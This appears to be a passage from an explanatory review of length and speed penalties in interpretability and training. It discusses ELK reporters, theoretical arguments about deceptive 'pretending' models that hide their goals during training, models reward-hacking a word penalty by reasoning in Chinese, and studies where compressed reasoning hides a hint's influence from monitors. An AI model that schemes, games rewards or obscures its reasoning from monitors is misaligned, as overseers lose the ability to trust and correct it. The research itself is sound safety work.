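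The team found connections of this kind in real models. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, a linear map made the subject's gender affect the number of the verb. Two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was a more worrying case, because researchers might well expect to find a variable for the carried 1. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the carry variable from the second sum to the first should change the answer to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find this variable. When the team added a linear map on just two coordinates after the rotation, many swaps had the predicted effect.

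Further tests suggested that the variable was spurious. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. When the team removed both directions from the model's activations, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random pairs left it at about 99.1 percent. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use these directions to add, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

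No reasonable penalty on length or time would have prevented this mistake. The additional map is a two-by-two matrix with four numbers, so it adds perhaps 64 bits of length and a handful of multiplications per use. A more direct check is to remove a supposed variable and see whether performance suffers.

### What researchers learned from probes

Researchers had a similar argument earlier about probes. A probe is a classifier that learns to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the network may have computed that property, or the probe may have learned to compute it from what remains of the input. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that activations can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. Without a limit on what the probe can compute, its success is therefore weak evidence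 of what the network contributed.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no pattern, so a high score shows that the probe can memorize. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a probe that scores 95 percent on parts of speech and 90 percent on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points. A simpler probe that scores 93 and 65 percent has a selectivity of 28 points, so its result is more informative despite its lower accuracy.

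Comparing a trained network with a random one works similarly. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, the eight-layer map scored close to 100 percent on both networks, so the difference between them is near zero. With unfamiliar names, the trained network scored much higher. But random weights are an imperfect baseline, because training can make information harder to extract. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before it, so their difference would be negative.

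In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov replaced accuracy with description length as the measure of a probe. Description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including any bits needed to describe the probe. One version uses prequential coding, like the simpler estimate of epiplexity, so the total depends on how quickly the probe learns. A probe that memorizes random labels may end up accurate, but it learns slowly, so its code is long. The same method could be applied to an alignment map by counting the bits needed to predict the effects of successive swaps. It would penalize a map that needs a lot of data to learn, but not one that runs slowly.

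Usable information, or V-information, limits the predictor in advance. Yilun Xu and colleagues introduced it in 2020. For a chosen class V of predictors, such as linear classifiers, the usable information that X contains about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average number of bits that any predictor in V needs to encode Y when given X, and H_V(Y) is the same quantity without X.

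In the small network for hierarchical equality, suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips. Then L is true half the time, so H_V(L) is one bit. A linear classifier can't predict L from x₁ and x₂ better than chance, so the inputs contain no usable information about L. It can recover the full bit from the two neurons that store L, because their sum is zero exactly when the pair matches. The network has therefore made the information usable, even though the ordinary mutual information with L is one bit in both cases.

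The result depends on V. If V also includes small nonlinear networks, the inputs already contain the full bit, and the network seems to have contributed nothing. The definition of V can limit running time, as epiplexity does, but it doesn't have to. Linear classifiers are fast, but that is a side effect of restricting V to linear functions.

### Scores that charge for time

Most recent scores for explanations of networks don't penalize computation time. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its accuracy score alone doesn't rule out contrived maps that are complex enough to pass. It reduces this risk by assigning a separate group of low-level variables to each high-level variable and by testing swaps of several variables at once. It leaves a penalty for complexity to future work.

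Some methods penalize long descriptions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. They look for components that are as simple as possible, and try to make each input require as few of them as possible. This favors short descriptions of what the network does on each input, but the score doesn't include computing time.

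In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues used explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy, and directly counted the computation needed to check each proof. Running a model on every possible input gives its exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A good explanation allows a fairly tight bound to be checked with much less. They compared 102 proof strategies for models that find the largest number in a list, and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the models worked.

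The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, proposed a related standard in *Competing with Sampling* (2025). Under this standard, an estimate of a network's average output from analyzing its weights should be at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time.

In both cases, the computation that counts is done by the person using the explanation, not by the network. This rules out an explanation that amounts to running the algorithm on every input, since it saves no work. It can also rule out a correct explanation that takes at least as much computation to use as running the network. The network that compares two pairs of bits has only 16 possible inputs, so trying them all is probably easier than any proof.

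## Penalizing running time when training a model

A time penalty could also influence which network training produces. Many networks can do equally well on the training data but behave differently later, and some researchers hope that penalizing computation would favor the ones people want. They have suggested using it to get a network to report what it knows, and to avoid networks that only pretend to share their trainers' goal.

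### Translating or simulating

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, is a network that takes the view from a camera and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the theft, but the video still shows a diamond. The trainers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer.

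Two different reporters could pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts and reads off the answer. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. Their answers agree throughout training and differ only later, when a theft leaves no visible trace. Selecting between them therefore requires something besides the training data, such as a penalty on length or running time.

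Whether the translator is shorter than the human simulator depends on how the predictor represents the world. The human simulator must contain everything a person would use to interpret the video, but its length stays the same whatever the predictor. The translator needs only the definitions of the concepts in the question, but if the predictor works with atoms or fields, the definition of a diamond in a room could be very long. A larger predictor could make it longer still.

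Penalizing running time also seems to favor the translator, because it can look up what the predictor has already computed, whereas the simulator has to infer a belief from the video for every question. But the predictor's size matters again, because if it has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to read a great many of them to answer even a simple question.

Some invented figures show how the choice of penalty affects the result:

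| Reporter | Length in bits | Steps per answer | Kt | KT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 1,000,000 | 10⁹ | 1,000,030 | about 10⁹ |
| Translator, small predictor | 200,000 | 10⁶ | 200,020 | 1.2 × 10⁶ |
| Translator, large predictor, reads few variables | 5,000,000 | 10⁷ | 5,000,023 | 1.5 × 10⁷ |
| Translator, large predictor, reads many variables | 5,000,000 | 10¹⁰ | 5,000,033 | about 10¹⁰ |

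With a small predictor, the translator is simpler than the simulator under both measures. With a large predictor, the translator is always more complex under Kt, because the logarithm of the running time is tiny compared with the difference in length. Under KT, the translator is still simpler if it reads few variables. The proposal therefore needs a penalty roughly proportional to running time, and it needs translation to be fast.

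Christiano and colleagues argue that the translator's advantage could last. Nobody can reason perfectly about the world, so a human simulator's answers are approximate and improve with more computation. A translator starts from the results of the predictor's computation, and this head start grows as the predictor does.

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is that the training questions may not be hard enough. If a simulator can answer all of them correctly with a fixed amount of computation, translation will be slower once the predictor is large enough. Adding extremely hard questions might not help, because both reporters could fail on them, as they might with an encrypted message. The trainers would need questions that a translator can answer but a simulator can't answer without much more computation. Switching to translation would also have to save more time than any other change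 to the simulator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a dataset, and they found this counterexample much less discouraging than the ones against their earlier ideas.

Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, was more skeptical. A very strong time penalty favors a lookup table of the training answers, so the measure must also penalize length. But a long enough translator can then score worse than the alternative, no matter how fast it runs.

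### Charging for the predictor's work

The trainers could also count the computation used to produce the variables that the reporter reads. A human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last. Suppose a thief hides the empty pedestal behind a fake screen that rips some hours later. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips.

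A penalty on running time might still favor a reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. If a thief tampers with the camera first and then decides whether to steal the diamond, this reporter would answer that the diamond is safe before any theft had happened.

Trainers might also ask about many related situations and penalize contradictory answers, which would give a simulator more to keep track of. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a reporter could still appear consistent with little computation, though they say their argument for this is far from conclusive. Requiring the answers to depend on the predictor's internal state wouldn't be enough either. In a counterexample from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the reporter uses that state as a random seed to pick an imaginary world that fits the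 video. This strategy is much shorter and faster than translating whenever simulating a person is.

All these arguments are thought experiments. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can conceive of a single way it could fail. We can't infer from their counterexamples how often real training would produce a human simulator.

### The cost of pretending

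The other proposal concerns a model that has a different goal from its trainers but behaves as they want during training, so that they won't change it. Such a model might act on its own goal once training is over. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, suspected that selecting purely for efficient computation would exclude such models. If a program goes through complicated reasoning to decide whether it should predict well, a smaller program could "skip straight to the answer". He saw a serious obstacle to proving this conjecture, because the unwanted reasoning could be so tangled up with the useful work that no efficient procedure could remove it.

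We can write the comparison with separate terms for length and time. Let A be the length of the model's general knowledge and planning ability, G the length of a description of the trainers' goal, S the length of the model's own goal, and D the length of a check for whether training is over. An honest model takes n steps per task.

| Model | Length | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A + G | n |
| Pretending, with the trainers' goal stored | A + G + S + D | n + time for the check |
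| Pretending, works out the trainers' goal each time | A + S + D | n + time for the check and the reasoning |

A pretending model that stores the trainers' goal is both longer and slower than the honest model, so any mixture of penalties on length and running time favors the honest one. A pretending model that works out the trainers' goal each time is also slower than the honest model, but it may be shorter because its own goal could be very simple.

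Suppose G is 2,000 bits, S and D together are 500 bits, n is a million steps, and the check and the reasoning together take 10,000 steps. The pretending model is then 1,500 bits shorter and 1 percent slower. It has the lower Kt, since 1 percent more time adds only about 0.014 bits. The honest model has the lower KT, by 8,500 bits. If we could choose how many bits each step adds to the score, the honest model would score lower at any value above 0.15.

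Hubinger notes that memory weakens the argument. If the pretending model could keep its conclusion from one task to the next and look it up in ten steps, it would win under KT by 1,490. A fixed time limit has a different weakness, because a model that finishes an easy task early has time left for other reasoning.

### Small circuits that learn

Hubinger (2019) argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that even the smallest circuit for a task could produce a pretending model. Some tasks, such as classifying an image using a given set of labeled examples, come with their own training data. For a wide enough range of these tasks, the smallest circuit may contain a learning algorithm that searches for a policy and then runs it.

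A fast search can still find a slow policy, because it finds one that is easy to find, which probably means a short one. Levin search, for instance, would find the brute-force program for the 20-bit device long before the direct algorithm. If the easiest policy to find for some task is a pretending one, the smallest circuit will find and run it.

Hubinger's proof combines all the tasks into one and requires the same average performance as before. The smallest circuit for the combined task is then the same circuit, with the same bad policy on the same inputs. A reader pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception or search, and would work for any other kind of behavior. The conclusion therefore depends on two conjectures, that the smallest circuit learns and that its learning goes wrong on at least one task.

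Another reader questioned the first assumption. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write the solution directly, but a circuit with the solution built in could skip the search, just as Christiano's smaller program skips the question of whether to predict well. Hubinger replied that stored solutions take more room with each new task, while a learning algorithm doesn't have to grow.

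This reply works better for circuits than for programs. In a comment on Carauleanu's *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (2021), Christiano explained that a program with random access can memorize a large table and use only part of it, but a circuit can't. He therefore thought that, for such a program, looking up an answer would always be faster than learning it. Carauleanu adds that compressing the table might also avoid much of the growth in program length.

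Carauleanu suggests that the argument could also fail if a time penalty during training affects the policy that the inner search finds. Running that policy is part of the total computation, so training might favor inner searches that look for fast policies. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee" and regards it as open. He concludes that a time penalty can't be the whole solution but may be part of one.

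Penalizing running time could also make models less useful. Hubinger gives the example of a program that predicts the motion of spheres in a box. If the spheres only collide with their neighbors during training, the fastest accurate program never checks for other collisions, and it fails once the spheres mix. A shorter program that checks every pair would keep working. Training data with more mixing would fix this particular mistake, but the trainers would have to know they needed it.

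### Estimating the extra reasoning

In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the extra computation that pretending would take into three parts. The model has to conclude that doing well in training serves its own goal, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to act. It may also try to undermine its trainers in the meantime by doing harmful things without getting caught.

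Carlsmith thinks the initial conclusion could be fairly easy to reach. Checking for a good opportunity seems harder, especially if the trainers keep setting traps that look like opportunities. Active sabotage would be harder still, but it is optional.

Carlsmith also makes a rough calculation for a network with 1,000 layers that can do at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to do well in training takes ten of those steps, it uses about 0.1 percent of the available computation. Pretending lets the model have a simpler goal. Carlsmith supposes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model, so a simpler goal would save no more than 0.0001 percent of them. As a share of the total, the extra computation is a thousand times larger than the saving in parameters.

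This comparison assumes that training gives a given percentage of computation about the same weight as the same percentage of parameters. Kt would weigh them very differently, since an extra 0.1 percent of running time adds about 0.0014 bits, while a million parameters at 16 bits each add 16 million bits. Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy" and notes that it may not apply to models that store their conclusions or do the extra reasoning in parallel with their other work. His best guess is that the burden of the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, but he thinks both could easily be too small to affect training at all.

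### Networks with a fixed running time

A more basic objection is that training can't shorten a standard neural network's running time. Its designers choose the number of layers and weights before training, and the network then does the same amount of arithmetic for every input, even if ten of its steps go into deciding whether to cooperate. Critics conclude that the Solomonoff prior, speed priors and circuit size are all irrelevant to deep learning, because training adjusts the weights of one fixed circuit and doesn't choose among programs of different lengths and speeds.

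Defenders answer that it is easy to restrict the analysis to algorithms that fit inside a network of a given size. These algorithms must share the same layers and weights, so whatever capacity the model uses for pretending is unavailable for its task. Critics have asked for a worked version of this analysis, and the defenders' answer needs one because the measures themselves don't describe how algorithms share a network.

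Even if the defenders are right, their answer changes the argument, because extra reasoning then counts against a model only if it makes the model worse at its task. In a network with spare capacity, it might not. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between reasoning that lowers a model's reward and reasoning that training disfavors for some other reason. A reader of Hubinger's 2022 article thought the most relevant prior for a neural network was how likely an algorithm is to arise from the network's random initial weights. That likelihood may have little to do with speed.

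Researchers have some experimental evidence about network size, though not about pretending. As networks get larger, performance on new data often improves, then gets worse, and then improves again. It tends to be worst when the network is only just large enough to fit its training data perfectly. Hubinger took this as evidence against choosing the smallest network that fits. But the experiments mainly varied layer width, which changes the total arithmetic but leaves the number of sequential steps about the same. Penalizing depth might therefore do less harm.

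### Charging for reasoning tokens

The objection loses some of its force when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each additional token requires another pass through the network, so running time varies from one answer to the next and trainers can penalize it directly. A simple reward is

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens

Like KT, a per-token penalty counts running time itself. The coefficient λ determines how many tokens cancel out the reward for a correct answer. The penalty doesn't count the computation within each pass, so a decision that the network can make in a single pass adds nothing to it.

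*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes training a one-billion-parameter Llama model with λ = 0.005. Over 50 training steps, the model's average response to a set of grade-school math problems shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. By the formula above, the average reward still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the reduction in the length penalty outweighed the loss in accuracy.

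*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports that early in training, a model's shorter responses were more likely to be correct, so a penalty on length mostly removed unnecessary reasoning. That relationship weakened as training went on, and the same penalty began to remove reasoning the model needed. Increasing the penalty's weight, λ, shortened the responses faster but also reduced training accuracy faster. According to *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025), shortening reasoning conflicts with improving accuracy because it makes a model's output less varied, while finding better solutions requires more variety. The paper proposes training for the two aims in separate stages.

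A more selective penalty can do much better. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how much each reasoning step raises the model's probability of the correct answer, and puts most of the penalty on steps that contribute little. This shortened reasoning by 56.3 percent on average and improved accuracy by 4.3 percent. Much of the original reasoning was therefore unnecessary, at least for these problems.

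Models can also reduce the measured length of their reasoning without doing less computation. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) counts the whole response, because a model could otherwise put its reasoning in the final answer. When MacDermott, Wei and colleagues penalized the number of words in 2025, models learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese, which normally has no spaces between words. An interpreter similarly looks short if its input isn't counted.

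### Does shorter reasoning still explain the answer?

None of these experiments compared honest models with pretending ones, so they don't test the conjecture that a time penalty excludes pretending. They do bear on a related hope, that people could read a model's reasoning and notice if something was wrong. MacDermott and colleagues found that their word penalty had no consistent effect on how well a monitor could do this.

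Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, ran a broader test with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained them on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using three kinds of length pressure:

- A cutoff stopped each response at a maximum length. As with K^t, a response that finished in time gained nothing by being shorter.
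- A target told the model how many tokens to use, and the reward fell if it used more or fewer. After training, the team tested targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
- A comparison gave correct responses more reward if they were shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

Each model had three targets, which made 15 settings. The team measured faithfulness by how much the reasoning helped other language models predict the trained model's answer to a similar question. The score is the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain. If the other models are right 70 percent of the time without the reasoning and 79 percent with it, the score is 9/30, or 30 percent.

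Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. Training Olmo3-7B with a target shortened its reasoning by around 70 percent and cut its faithfulness score from 38.4 to about 21 percent. But shorter reasoning wasn't always less faithful. The comparison method shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65 percent and raised its score from 29.8 to 33.1 percent.

The losses occurred mainly because models answered less consistently. Changes in consistency correlated with changes in faithfulness at 0.87, compared with 0.46 for changes in length. One task was to predict diabetes from patient records. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99 percent of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it also answered yes about half the time for prediabetic patients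 and a quarter of the time for patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but this explanation no longer predicted its answers well.

Some of the loss came from the reasoning itself. When a change in the question changed the model's answer, reading the reasoning made the other models' predictions slightly worse even before training. In 10 of the 15 settings, training increased this effect by 3 to 8 percentage points.

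The team also tested whether a monitor that read only the reasoning could detect when something had influenced the answer. In one test, the model learned a user's opinions before giving advice. The monitor's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, never fell by more than 0.08 when the reasoning was up to 70 percent shorter. Mentioning the user's views takes only a sentence, so even short reasoning can include it.

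Another test added a misleading hint to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favored a particular wrong answer. Most settings lowered the monitor's score by 0.1 or less, but the 512-token target lowered it by more than 0.2 for all three models. With that target, among Qwen3-8B's responses that gave the hinted answer, the monitor classified 40 percent as ignoring the hint, up from 6 percent before training. Qwen3-4B's responses more often mentioned the hint as if it only confirmed a conclusion the model had reached by itself. In these responses, the pressure to be brief had removed the acknowledgment that the hint influenced the answer, but the model still gave the hinted answer.

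The monitor's score depended more on how much training had compressed a model's reasoning than on how long the reasoning was. Olmo3-7B trained with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B trained with the cutoff, but the monitor scored 0.49 on Olmo3-7B and 0.83 on Qwen3-8B. Longer reasoning isn't always easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that raising the maximum response length while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics made its reasoning less monitorable in most domains.
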